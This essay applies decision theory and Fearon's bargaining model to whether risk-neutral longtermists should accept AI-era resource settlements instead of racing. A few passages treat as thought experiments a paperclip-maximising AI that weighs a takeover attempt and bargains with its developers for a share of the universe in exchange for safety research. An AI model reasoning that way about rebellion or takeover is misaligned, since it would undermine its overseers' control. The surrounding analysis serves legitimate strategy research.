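# Why risk-neutral longtermists may still prefer AI settlements over racing

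## Linear value and the choice between racing and settling

The country or company that first builds sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence may gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder can take control of nearly all the resources humanity will ever have. A *race* is a competition to build that AI first. A *settlement* is an agreement that fixes each party's share of future resources and removes the contest to be first. If the parties race, one may get almost everything and the others almost nothing, or the race may end in an *existential catastrophe*, meaning extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Parties that settle give up the chance of getting almost everything in exchange for a share they can count on.

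Forethought, a research organisation, sketches such a deal in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026; AGI is artificial general intelligence). In this deal, the United States and China agree on a fixed division of future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate, and they install automated systems to monitor and enforce the agreement. Companies or coalitions could face the same choice.

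Most people would readily accept a generous settlement, since half of everything is already far more than they could use. Settling is harder to justify to someone for whom twice as much is always exactly twice as good. She values a sure half of the cosmos the same as an even chance of all of it, so if she ought to settle, it must be for some reason other than that half is plenty.

### Two attitudes under one word

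Economists would call that person risk-neutral, but the term covers two separate attitudes. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak illustrates the difference with two people who both prefer a sure $50 to a coin flip between $0 and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather guarantee himself $50 than risk ending up with nothing. Alice's reason concerns what the outcomes are worth to her, while Bob's concerns the gamble as a whole. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, an agent picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. The theory represents both Alice and Bob as people for whom money has diminishing value, so Buchak argues that it misses a real part of how people reason from ends to means.

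A *linear valuer* considers twice the resources put to good use exactly twice as good, at any scale. A *risk-neutral* person ranks gambles by their expected value alone. Bob values money linearly but is not risk-neutral. Alice may well be risk-neutral about value, maximising the expected good her money does her, and still refuse the coin-flip. Someone must have both attitudes to be indifferent between the $50 and the flip.

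*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), also from Forethought, describes an imaginary machine that tries to maximise the expected number of paperclips. If every unit of resources yields the same number of paperclips, the machine is risk-neutral in resources too, so with a 50% chance of taking over the universe it would turn down any offer of less than half the universe's resources. If each extra unit instead yielded fewer paperclips than the last, the same machine, with the same attitude to gambles, would accept less than half.

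### Who holds both, and how much is at stake

Certain longtermists are the most likely to combine the two attitudes. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe longtermism as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is among the main moral priorities of the present. Greaves and William MacAskill defend a stronger version. In *Summary*, a digest of their paper, Thornley presents it as the claim that what matters most about present actions is their effect on the far future. Longtermists in this stronger sense apply that claim to today's most important decisions.

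That view alone implies neither attitude. Someone can care enormously about the far future and still think the tenth galaxy adds less value than the first. Wilkinson's *The unexpected value of the future* lists the further premises that usually accompany that view. Additivity ranks outcomes by the total value of the individual lives in them. Impartiality gives future lives the same weight as present ones. Expected value theory ranks risky options by their probability-weighted total value. Total utilitarians, who rate a world by its total wellbeing, are committed to the first two and commonly add the third.

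If value is additive and twice the resources can support twice as many equally good lives, then value is linear in resources. Forethought's essay series *Better Futures* treats total utilitarianism as the standard example of a linear view and ties linearity to separability, the idea that the value each parcel of resources adds does not depend on how the others are used. A galaxy of flourishing lives is then worth the same whether it is the only one or the last of billions. Linearity is only approximate at small scales, where specialisation and trade, for example, can increase the returns to additional resources. The approximation is good over very large regions because the universe is roughly uniform at that scale.

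The link to risk neutrality depends partly on how one measures value. *Better Futures* defines its scale using gambles, with extinction at 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly reach at 1. A future has value 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of extinction. On that scale, saying that half the resources are half as good means that they are exactly as good as that gamble. *Better Futures* points out that a person could still rate a gamble as better but follow a rule against taking it, because a theory of what is good does not by itself determine what to do. A risk-neutral linear valuer has no such rule and chooses whichever option she ranks higher.

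The same series estimates that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society filling the whole Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what a linear valuer might hope for. It also compares a guaranteed utopia confined to the solar system with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. The gamble has an expected yield of something like 200,000 galaxies, so on a linear view it is vastly better than the safe utopia. Many people take this as a reason to reject linear value altogether.

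Rejecting it is harder than it looks, though. Some theories put a ceiling on how good the universe as a whole can be, which seems to guarantee diminishing returns. But if the universe contains vast numbers of other civilisations, everything humanity does shifts the total only slightly, and over so short a stretch a curve is nearly straight. Such theories behave as linear ones in practice. (A few total utilitarians might move the other way. If the best use of resources were to search for some means of creating infinite value, they would try the likeliest avenues first, and later resources would matter less.)

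Linear values need not be altruistic either. *Convergence and Compromise*, another essay in the series, gives examples of someone who wants 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, and of people who want galaxies for their own sake, like collector's items. Such cosmic-scale values are very unusual today. They may become more common as people grow richer, because people who have satisfied the wants with quickly diminishing returns will spend extra money on the others. Billionaires' giving is evidence against this prediction, at least for altruism. They give away about $50 billion a year, which is about 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

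### The argument from abundance

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, suggested that agents with different values may do better in expectation by compromising than by fighting a winner-takes-all contest. The reason depends on what they want. Eric Drexler, who writes on the long-range prospects of technology, offered an explanation based on sheer abundance.

In the conference talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) began with two parties dividing a fixed stock, where whatever one gains the other loses. Suppose each holds half a unit. If the stock grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of the new total, the other drops from 0.5 units to 0.15 and has a strong reason to fight. If the stock grows a thousandfold, a party left with only 10% has 100 units, 200 times what it started with.

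Drexler then assumed that utility follows the logarithm of resources, so that each doubling adds the same amount of value. In base-10 logarithms, a party that starts with half a unit gains 3 points from an equal share of the thousandfold stock (500 units) and 3.26 from a 90% share. If resources expand by only 50%, the corresponding gains are 0.18 and 0.43. Taking the larger share therefore more than doubles the party's gain after the 50% expansion, but increases it by less than a tenth after the thousandfold one.

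An attempt to take nearly everything can also fail. "Greed brings risk," as Drexler put it, because such an attempt creates conflict that a fairer claim would not. Even if failure only returned the greedy party to its starting half-unit, a failure chance of about 8% would be enough to make the equal share the better choice. Drexler concluded that each party should aim for a division that the others find reasonably fair. He called the region where everyone gains hugely "Paretotopia", after the economists' term "Pareto improvement", a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off.

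The argument is much weaker for a linear valuer in the same position. An equal share brings her 499.5 additional units, while a 90% share brings 899.5, or 1.8 times as much. She would therefore try for the larger share unless the chance of failure exceeded about 44%.

Even for people with diminishing returns, logarithmic utility alone is not enough to support the argument. Drexler conceded this in a footnote to his 2024 essay, also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling has the same value, so a rise from $100 million to $200 million a year is worth as much as one from $100,000 to $200,000. On a base-10 scale, the gap between a 50% share and a 90% share is therefore about a quarter of a point whether the stock has grown by half or a thousandfold. It looks small only beside the 3 points that a thousandfold expansion adds. Drexler replies that real people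 care far more about doubling what they have now than about doubling a windfall, and that decision-makers in effect face one very large step. His later overview, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, keeps the condition of a single large step. If growth came in stages, with a new decision at each, the parties would still have much of the old reason to fight over every increment.

### A gamble worked through

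The Forethought article on early agreements turns the argument from abundance into an explicit gamble. Two powers hold 10 units of resources each. Without a deal, one of them will certainly gain the decisive advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser will fall back to 1. Both have logarithmic utility, u(r) = log₁₀(r), which makes 10,000 units worth 4 points and a single unit worth 0. A side with probability p of winning therefore has an expected utility of

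4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p.

Its *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed amount it would value exactly as much as the gamble, is 10^(4p) units. At even odds, that is 10², or 100 units, while an equal split would give each side 5,000. Each side would accept anything over 100 units, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 of the 10,000 units to bargain over. Both would still accept the equal split even at odds of 92 to 8.

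A linear valuer judges the same gamble by its expected number of units, 10,000p + 1(1 − p). At even odds this is 5,000.5, half a unit more than she would get from an equal split, so she slightly prefers the gamble.

| Chance of winning | Sure amount that matches the gamble, logarithmic utility | Sure amount that matches the gamble, linear value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 units | 1,001 units |
| 50% | 100 units | 5,000.5 units |
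| 90% | 3,981 units | 9,000 units |
| 99% | 9,120 units | 9,900 units |

The difference is largest for the party less likely to win. With a 10% chance of winning, a party with logarithmic utility would accept 2.5 units, less than it holds today, to avoid the gamble. A party with linear utility and the same chance would want 400 times as much.

The two figures in the even-odds row differ because linear utility gives the arithmetic mean of the two outcomes, while logarithmic utility gives the geometric mean, √(10,000 × 1) = 100, which is very sensitive to the worse outcome. If the loser kept its present 10 units, the logarithmic certainty equivalent would rise from 100 to 316; if the loser kept a hundredth of a unit, it would fall to 10. Either change would move the linear valuer's figure by less than 5 units, because that figure depends almost entirely on the size of the prize and the chance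 of winning it.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* also gives an argument for making a deal early that depends on diminishing returns. If both sides form their estimates rationally, today's probability of winning is their best guess at tomorrow's. But news can make the odds more lopsided, which shrinks the surplus by more than closer odds would enlarge it. At 99 to 1, only 879 of the 9,800 units remain. The expected surplus therefore falls as the parties wait. For a linear valuer, the least she would accept to give up the gamble is proportional to her chance of winning. On average, that amount will be the same tomorrow as it is today, so this argument gives her no reason to hurry.

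In this gamble, someone always wins and all 10,000 units survive the contest. If abundance cannot persuade a linear valuer to take a sure share, any reason to settle must come from something else.

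## The smallest share a linear valuer should accept

A race to build decisive AI may have no winner. The competitors may lose control of their systems or go to war over them, and the resources each hoped to capture may then do no good. This possibility matters even to a risk-neutral linear valuer, because it lowers the expected value of racing and therefore the smallest guaranteed share she should accept instead.

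### The threshold

Suppose a value of 1 means that her side controls all future resources and uses them well, while 0 means that no resources are used well. Because she values resources linearly, a share *s* of them is worth *s*. Let *r* be the probability that a race ends in existential catastrophe, and let *p* be the probability that her side wins if there is no catastrophe. A race can then end in catastrophe, a win for her side, or a loss for her side without catastrophe.

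| Ending | Probability | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | r | 0 |
| Her side wins | (1 − r)p | 1 |
| The rival wins | (1 − r)(1 − p) | 0 |

Being risk-neutral, she multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results. Only a victory for her side contributes anything, so racing is worth p(1 − r). A settlement that is certain to give her a share s is worth s. She should therefore accept when

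s > p(1 − r)

and race when s is smaller. With even odds and a 10% risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and any share above 45% is an improvement.

The formula is simple because it makes several assumptions. It assumes that the loser of the race gets nothing and places no value on what the rival controls, so defeat and extinction both have zero value to her. Many people would value defeat more highly than extinction, which would change the result considerably. The formula also assumes that the risk of catastrophe is the same whoever wins, although some supporters of racing think their own side would be more careful. Finally, it assumes that the settlement is safe, that both parties keep to it, and that it leaves as many resources to divide as a race without catastrophe would.

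Valuing catastrophe at zero is also an assumption. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing between racing and pausing. It sets the value of a safe win at 1 and the cost of catastrophe above 1, on the ground that human extinction could be a loss far exceeding any strategic gain. A linear longtermist can't easily use this argument. Everything that exists today is a tiny fraction of what the future could hold, so losing it adds little to the loss, and the zero already accounts for losing the future. She would value a catastrophe well below zero only if what followed was actively bad, such as a universe containing vast suffering. If catastrophe had a value of −C, her threshold would be p(1 − r) − rC. In the even race with a 10% risk, a C of 0.5 would lower the threshold from 45% to 40%.

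### The same sum without catastrophe

If r is zero, the threshold is p. The paperclip-maximising AI in *Risk-Averse AIs* has an even chance of taking over, so it demands at least half the universe. If a takeover attempt also had a 20% chance of destroying everything the AI wanted, and cooperating carried no such danger, it should accept any share over 40%.

The AI would also demand a lot in return for a small reduction in its chance of winning. In another of the essay's examples, its developers want it to do a piece of safety research that would reduce its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. They would have to promise it almost 2% of the universe. If the AI keeps its promised share x after a failed rebellion, then 0.49 + 0.51x must be at least 0.5, so x must be at least 1.96%. In any partial deal like this one, a linear valuer will demand a share in proportion to the chance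 of winning she gives up.

Tomasik applies the same reasoning to contests between value systems. If two movements have equal chances of controlling the first artificial general intelligence, each has an expected value of 50 out of 100, so each should accept only a compromise worth more than 50. He notes that the political scientist James Fearon made much the same argument about war. Fearon held that two states with perfect information should always prefer negotiating to fighting, on terms that roughly match each side's chance of winning. Tomasik also gives the example of two evenly matched bull seals fighting over a harem of 100 cows. Splitting the harem gives each bull the same 50 cows he could expect from fighting, without the injuries. The risk of catastrophe favors compromise in the AI race in the same way.

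Without some such loss, a linear valuer has no reason to prefer an even split to an even chance of taking everything. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a model where agents can see one another's strategies. Agents that cooperate only if others do come out ahead whenever sharing is worth more than half as much as taking everything. For an agent with linear utility, sharing is worth exactly half, so cooperation yields no surplus.

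The catastrophe term appears in work on arms control. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study devices built into AI chips that would let countries check one another's compliance with an agreement. In an appendix, they ask when a state would gain by secretly breaking such an agreement and starting a race. They set the value of the agreement at 1 and write U(W) for the value of winning. The agreement is stable if

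U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1,

where P(doom) is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and P(W | D) is the chance that the first side to defect goes on to win. A linear state that gets a share s from the agreement values winning at 1/s. Substituting 1/s for U(W) turns the inequality into s > p(1 − r), except that p is now the winning chance of a state that has stolen a head start.

Aarne and Petrie put U(W) for linear states somewhere between 2 and 10, which corresponds to shares between a half and a tenth. They doubt that real states are linear and use 1.5 in their main example. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, the agreement in that example holds unless the defector's chance of winning exceeds 74%. At the same risk, a linear state with a half share would defect if its chance of winning exceeded 56%. The risk would have to be about a third to raise that threshold to 74%.

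One of the thresholds they print needs correcting. They write that cooperation is stable whatever the odds of winning if P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W), but their inequality implies 1 − 1/U(W). The two thresholds are equal when U(W) is 2, but for a linear state with a tenth of the resources, U(W) is 10. Under the printed threshold, a risk of just over 10% would stop that state from defecting even if it were sure to win, when the risk would in fact have to exceed 90%.

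### How much a given risk is worth

Each entry below is the smallest share worth accepting, p(1 − r), assuming that the settlement is safe.

| Chance of winning (p) | r = 1% | r = 10% | r = 30% | r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 45% | 35% | 25% |
| 90% | 89.1% | 81% | 63% | 45% |

A linear valuer should make only small concessions to avoid small risks. If she is evenly matched with her rival and racing carries a 1% chance of losing everything, she should give up at most half a percentage point of the future to avoid that risk. This is about 100 million galaxies if humanity could reach 20 billion, but she could gain or lose billions in the race itself, and she values every galaxy equally.

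A linear valuer should concede at most p × r, the difference between its chance of winning and its threshold. At the same level of risk, a party with a 90% chance of winning should therefore be willing to concede nine times as many percentage points as one with a 10% chance, because it has nine times as much to lose in a catastrophe, but it will still demand a far larger share. It should accept an equal division only if it believes that racing carries a risk of catastrophe above 44%, while the party with a 10% chance should welcome an equal division however safe the race is. At a 92% chance of winning, a party with logarithmic utility would accept half even if racing carried no risk of catastrophe, while a linear valuer would need the risk to be at least about 46%.

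Much therefore depends on p, which nobody can observe directly. Roussel and colleagues derive it from the leader's advantage in capability, Δ, and from the uncertainty about the technology, σ:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

A lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 73% chance of winning when σ is 0.1, but only 62% when σ is 0.2. If a race carries a 10% risk, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the leader's threshold from 66% to 56% and raises the laggard's from 24% to 34%. The units of capability are arbitrary, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't measure any real race. Still, a lead is worth less when people know less about what it takes to build the technology, so the leader should be more willing to settle.

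The table also treats p and r as independent, which is least plausible for a strong favourite facing a high risk. Aarne and Petrie point out that a side almost certain to win could give up some of its lead to proceed more carefully. That would lower r and make racing worth more to that side than the bottom right-hand entry suggests.

### When the settlement carries risk too

Under most settlements that divide the benefits of advanced AI, somebody still builds it. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The extra decade may make the technology much safer, but the world still builds it eventually, and something could go wrong.

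Let c be the probability of existential catastrophe under the settlement. The promised share is worth having only if the settled world survives, so its expected value is s(1 − c). She should accept when s(1 − c) exceeds p(1 − r), or

s > p(1 − r)/(1 − c).

If an even race carries a 20% risk and a settlement carries a 10% risk, the original formula gives a threshold of 40%, while the corrected one gives 0.4/0.9, or 44.4%. Citing the total risk from AI as a reason to settle therefore overstates the case for settling, unless settling would remove all of that risk.

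A risk that is the same on both paths doesn't change the threshold. If an asteroid, or some flaw that no amount of caution would find, has a 10% chance of ending civilisation whether or not the parties race, both options lose a tenth of their value. Risk lowers the threshold only by the proportion of the settlement's survival chance that racing would destroy, (r − c)/(1 − c). In the example, racing cuts the chance of survival from 90% to 80%, a loss of one-ninth, so the threshold is eight-ninths of 50%, or 44.4%.

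The same ten-point gap in risk between racing and settling justifies a larger concession when both are more dangerous. If racing carries a 10% risk and settling none, an evenly matched party should accept a share as small as 45%. If racing carries a 60% risk and settling 50%, it should accept as little as 40%, because racing cuts the chance of survival by a fifth, from 50% to 40%.

The correction can also work against settling. If c is greater than r, perhaps because an agreement drives development into secret and less careful projects, she needs a share larger than her chance of winning. In an even race with a 10% risk, a settlement with a 20% risk would have to give her over 56%. If she had a 90% chance of winning and the risks were the same, the required share would be 101%, so no settlement could compensate her for the extra danger.

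A related cancellation has led to pessimism about whether fear of catastrophe can stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models competitors deciding when to deploy a dangerous system. A catastrophe harms them all equally, so the harm drops out of the condition that determines when they deploy, and making the catastrophe worse deters nobody. The competitors may race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. But a settlement removes the contest for both sides, whereas a competitor that holds back alone leaves its rival racing and so may avoid little of the danger. In the same model, a suitable degree of prize-sharing, through *windfall clauses* that commit a winner to passing on part of its gains, would remove the incentive to deploy too early.

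### When the loser keeps something

Aarne and Petrie concede that counting defeat as equal to catastrophe is unrealistic, because states would probably prefer conquest by other humans to destruction by AI. A defeated party might also keep a substantial part of its resources. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that it is not obvious that the winner of a race would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

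Suppose the loser keeps a fraction k of all resources and the winner gets the rest. Racing is then worth

(1 − r)[p(1 − k) + (1 − p)k].

At even odds, k makes no difference. A party gives up as much when it wins as it keeps when it loses, so its threshold is still (1 − r)/2. At other odds, letting the loser keep a small share moves the threshold towards that value, so weaker parties should hold out for more and stronger parties should accept less. If k and the race risk are both 10%, a party with a 90% chance of winning should accept anything over 73.8%, compared with 81% when k is zero. A party with a 10% chance should hold out for 16.2%, up from 9%.

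Losing might instead bring benefits that take nothing from the winner, such as cures for diseases. Roussel and colleagues allow for this by giving a safe loss the value 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, while a safe win is still worth 1. Racing is then worth (1 − r)[p + (1 − p)(1 − W)]. In one of their cases W is 0.7, so a safe loss is worth 0.3. In an even race with a 10% risk, this raises the value of racing from 0.45 to 0.585. Half the resources would then no longer seem enough, though the linear valuer would presumably also get some benefits from the rival's half of a settlement.

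Letting the loser keep part of a fixed stock gives an evenly matched linear valuer no more reason to race. But if the loser benefits without reducing what the winner gets, racing becomes more attractive to every linear valuer with any chance of losing.

### Someone who is neither a state nor a laboratory

Most people with linear longtermist values run neither a government nor an AI company, and whichever side wins won't give them control of the galaxies. An impartial linear valuer can't treat p as the chance that her own country wins, because her country could win without putting all future resources to good use.

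Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* considers a future in which most people are self-interested or follow a misguided ideology, while a fraction want to devote most of their resources to promoting the good. If an impartial person's country won total victory and a fifth of its resources ended up serving what she values, that victory would be worth 0.2 to her. For her, then, p is the expected fraction of all resources that would serve her values after a race without catastrophe.

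Suppose country A has a 60% chance of winning and would devote 30% of its resources to ends she values, while country B has a 40% chance and would devote 10%. Then

p = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22.

If the race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, it is worth 0.198 to her. Measured the same way, an equal division between A and B is worth half of 30% plus half of 10%, or 0.20, so she should narrowly prefer a safe settlement that divides things equally. If the race carried a 5% risk, it would be worth 0.209 and she should prefer to race.

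Her government may require a larger share than she does. If country A's leaders are linear valuers who care only about what A controls, a 60% chance of winning and a 10% risk give them a threshold of 54%. They should therefore refuse the equal division that she would accept at the same risk. She can accept less because a third of what she values in A's victory would also come about if B won.

The terms of the division matter to a linear valuer only to the extent that the two countries would use resources differently. If each would devote 20% of its resources to ends she values, every division gives her 0.2, and she should favour whichever path is even slightly safer. If A would devote 30% and B nothing, racing without catastrophe is worth 0.18 and an equal division 0.15, so she should prefer the division only if racing carries a risk of catastrophe above about 17%. Some of her uncertainty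 about p is therefore uncertainty about politics and moral psychology, which comparing chips or research talent cannot resolve.

She also has to estimate how many people will share her values later. Tomasik, who wants to reduce the suffering of wild animals, thinks that his movement is small but could grow a great deal, and he would not compromise early for too little in return. He compares this to valuing a startup, whose founders may do better by refusing a buyer and waiting, or may regret it. Groupon's founders may have regretted turning down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, since the company's market value was below that by 2012. Growth in support for her values would make a settlement worth more to her, as well as a race, provided the settlement divides resources between countries and lets opinion within them change. If it instead divided resources between value systems according to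 their present support, her share would stay fixed at today's level.

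## Whether two linear rivals have a split to agree on

A settlement requires both sides to agree. If one insists on at least 54% of future resources and the other on at least 50%, no split can satisfy both, even if each demand looks reasonable alone. Political scientists have studied the same problem in war.

### The bargaining range

Fearon (1995) starts *Rationalist Explanations for War* from the point that wars are costly, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory or power the war ends in. Showing that each side expected to gain from war therefore doesn't explain why they fought. To explain the war, one has to show what kept them from a bargain that both would have preferred.

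In the model, states A and B dispute something divisible, such as a stretch of territory, and x is the fraction that goes to A. If they fight, A takes everything with probability p and B takes everything with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, measured on the same scale as the prize. For risk-neutral states, war is then worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A prefers peace if x is above p − cA, and B prefers it if x is below p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer every split in the interval

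(p − cA, p + cB)

to fighting. This is the *bargaining range*. Its width is cA + cB, so it exists whenever fighting costs the two sides anything at all.

Fearon illustrates this with two people dividing $100. They can keep whatever split they agree on, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both gain from any split that gives each person more than $30.

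The result depends on three assumptions. One is that both states know there is a true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. Another is that neither state is risk-seeking, which excludes anyone for whom twice the resources is more than twice as good. A linear valuer is risk-neutral, so it just meets this condition. Two risk-averse states would have a range of settlements they both prefer to war even if war had no costs, but for two linear states the range is only as wide as the costs they avoid by not fighting.

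The remaining assumption is that the states can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon thinks they usually can, because they can add side payments or link the dispute to other issues. President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it, and Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Linear rivals need this assumption least, because a risk-neutral linear valuer values a 58% chance of controlling everything exactly as much as a certain 58% share. If the future proved hard to divide, they could use a fair lottery instead.

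### Catastrophe in place of the costs of war

In an AI race, the risk of existential catastrophe can play the part of the costs of war. Assume again that the settlement is safe and that the loser of a race gets nothing. A's acceptance threshold is p(1 − r), B's is (1 − p)(1 − r), and together they come to

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − r) = 1 − r.

The two sides' minimum demands add up to less than the whole, leaving the fraction r to bargain over. A's share can be anything between p(1 − r) and p(1 − r) + r.

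Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning the race, and the race carries a 20% risk of leaving both rivals with nothing. Racing then gives A an expected 48% of the resources and B an expected 32%, so both would accept any split that gives A between 48% and 68%. In Fearon's notation, with p as A's chance of winning and r as the risk, cA is pr, or 12 percentage points, and cB is (1 − p)r, or 8 points.

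If racing is perfectly safe, there is only one split that both rivals would accept. In Tomasik's example, a paperclip maximiser has a two-thirds chance of winning and a staple maximiser has a one-third chance, so neither gains from a guaranteed two-to-one split. If racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the paperclip maximiser would accept as little as 60% and the staple maximiser as little as 30%.

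The settlement's own risk, c, narrows the range of splits that both rivals would accept to (r − c)/(1 − c), where r is the risk from racing. If racing carries a 20% risk and settling carries a 10% risk, the range is about 11 percentage points wide.

A settlement may also leave less to divide, for instance by slowing development. If it reduces total resources by a fraction d, the surplus falls from r to r − d. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a version of this trade-off with two profit-maximising firms. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology. A safety level, representing alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed, and disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds this level. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, profits grow when the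 firms advance together.

Keeping pace with safety is at least as good for both firms as racing together if the effective annual hazard of racing is at least (1 − g) times the rate at which their profits would grow at top speed. If profits would grow by 5% a year and safety advances at half the firms' top speed (g = 0.5), the hazard must be at least 2.5% a year. Below that level, the firms have too little to gain from slowing down together.

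A hazard sufficient for restraint doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh find an intermediate band of risk in which racing and pacing are both *equilibria*, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Two firms in that band could keep racing because each expects the other to race.

### Lopsided odds

The width of the range does not depend on p, because a higher chance of A winning raises A's threshold by exactly as much as it lowers B's. In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, by contrast, two powers with logarithmic utility divide 10,000 units, and the gains from a deal shrink as one side pulls ahead.

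| Stronger side's chance of winning | Surplus, logarithmic utility, safe race | Surplus, linear value, 20% race risk | Shares the stronger linear side could take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 20% | 40% to 60% |
| 90% | 60.2% | 20% | 72% to 92% |
| 95% | 36.9% | 20% | 76% to 96% |
| 99% | 8.8% | 20% | 79.2% to 99.2% |

Parties with logarithmic utility gain mainly by removing uncertainty about who will win, and at odds of 99 to 1 little of that uncertainty is left. Linear parties gain only by avoiding catastrophe, which would destroy the same total value whoever was ahead. Lopsided odds therefore change how linear parties would divide the value, but not how much they gain in total from a deal. But lopsided odds quickly rule out an equal split. If racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, linear rivals can both accept an equal split only if neither has more than a 62.5% chance of winning.

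The difference also affects who wants to wait. With logarithmic utility and a fixed rule for dividing the surplus, the Forethought article finds that the weaker side wants to sign early, while the stronger side has some reason to hold out. Linear rivals who always divide the surplus equally don't have this conflict, because neither expects its share to change on average as news about the odds arrives. Waiting still exposes both to any danger in the meantime.

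All of this treats r as fixed. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states are most tempted to speed up by cutting corners when they are nearly level. If an even race carried a 20% risk and a race with a clear favourite only 5%, the surplus would fall from 20 points to 5 as one side pulled away. Linear rivals might then find a deal easier to reach at even odds after all, but only because an even race would be more dangerous.

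### When both sides expect to win

Rivals often disagree about their chances. Let a be A's estimate of its own chance of winning and b be B's estimate of its own. A demands a(1 − r) and B demands b(1 − r), so their demands are compatible only if

a + b < 1/(1 − r).

When the two sides agree about the odds, a and b sum to 1, and any race risk above zero satisfies the condition. When both are optimistic, the sum exceeds 1, and the excess narrows the range of splits both would accept. In Fearon's $100 example, two people who are each certain of victory both value fighting at $80, so no split of the $100 gives both of them enough.

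If two sides each put their own chance of winning at 60% and the race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, each demands at least 54%. Those demands total 108%, so no split satisfies both. If the risk is 20%, each demands at least 48%, for a total of 96%, which leaves 4 points to divide between them.

| The two sides' estimates of their own chances | Sum | Race risk above which a deal exists |
|---|---|---|
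| 50% and 55% | 1.05 | 4.8% |
| 55% and 55% | 1.10 | 9.1% |
| 60% and 60% | 1.20 | 16.7% |
| 75% and 75% | 1.50 | 33.3% |
| 100% and 100% | 2.00 | 50% |

This much optimism would hardly affect parties with logarithmic utility. In Forethought's 10,000-unit gamble, a side that puts its chance of winning at 60% will accept any settlement above 251 units. Two such sides together demand only about 5% of the total, even with no risk of catastrophe. For linear rivals, a modest disagreement about the odds can matter as much as the whole danger of the race.

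Optimism about winning is less of an obstacle to a settlement if winning is worth less. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon doubts that advanced AI would let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. A loser able to destroy some of the winner's cities might keep a substantial share of all resources. If it kept a quarter, a side that put its chance of winning at 60% would expect 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 25% = 55% of the resources from a race without catastrophe. If the race carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, that side would accept no less than 49.5%, so two equally confident sides could narrowly agree on an equal split.

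Rivals may also disagree about the danger. If A and B agree that A has a 60% chance of winning, there is a range of splits both would accept even if only one of them is worried. When only A believes in a 20% race risk, A demands 48% and B demands 40%, leaving 12 points to divide. When only B believes in it, the demands are 60% and 32%, leaving 8. Only the worried party will accept less than its chance of winning, so an unworried A would never take less than 60%.

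### Private information and bluffing

Two fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win. Fearon takes this principle from the economist John Harsanyi and concludes that rational rivals can disagree only if at least one knows something the other doesn't. Nationalist fervour or the complexity of a war could also produce conflicting estimates, but Fearon counts those as failures or limits of rationality. Private knowledge alone isn't quite enough to explain the disagreement, because a rival's confidence is itself evidence that it may know something, and if the two sides pooled what they knew, they would find the range. We also need to explain why they don't pool it.

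Fearon argues that each side wants a good bargain as well as a peaceful one, so it has reasons to exaggerate or hide its strength. For example, before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. These estimates add up to nearly 1.5. Linear rivals that far apart would need a race risk of about a third before any split was acceptable to both. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and revealing the plan of attack might have ruined it.

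Advanced AI may make such disagreements more likely. In another chapter of the 2025 collection, Kreps points out that AI has no visible counterpart to a missile count, because developers keep much of their progress in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* similarly notes that satellites can help an outsider estimate a data centre's capacity, but can't show which algorithms it runs or what the resulting systems can do. The problem will get worse if developers keep their best models for internal use, although a well-placed spy would reduce it.

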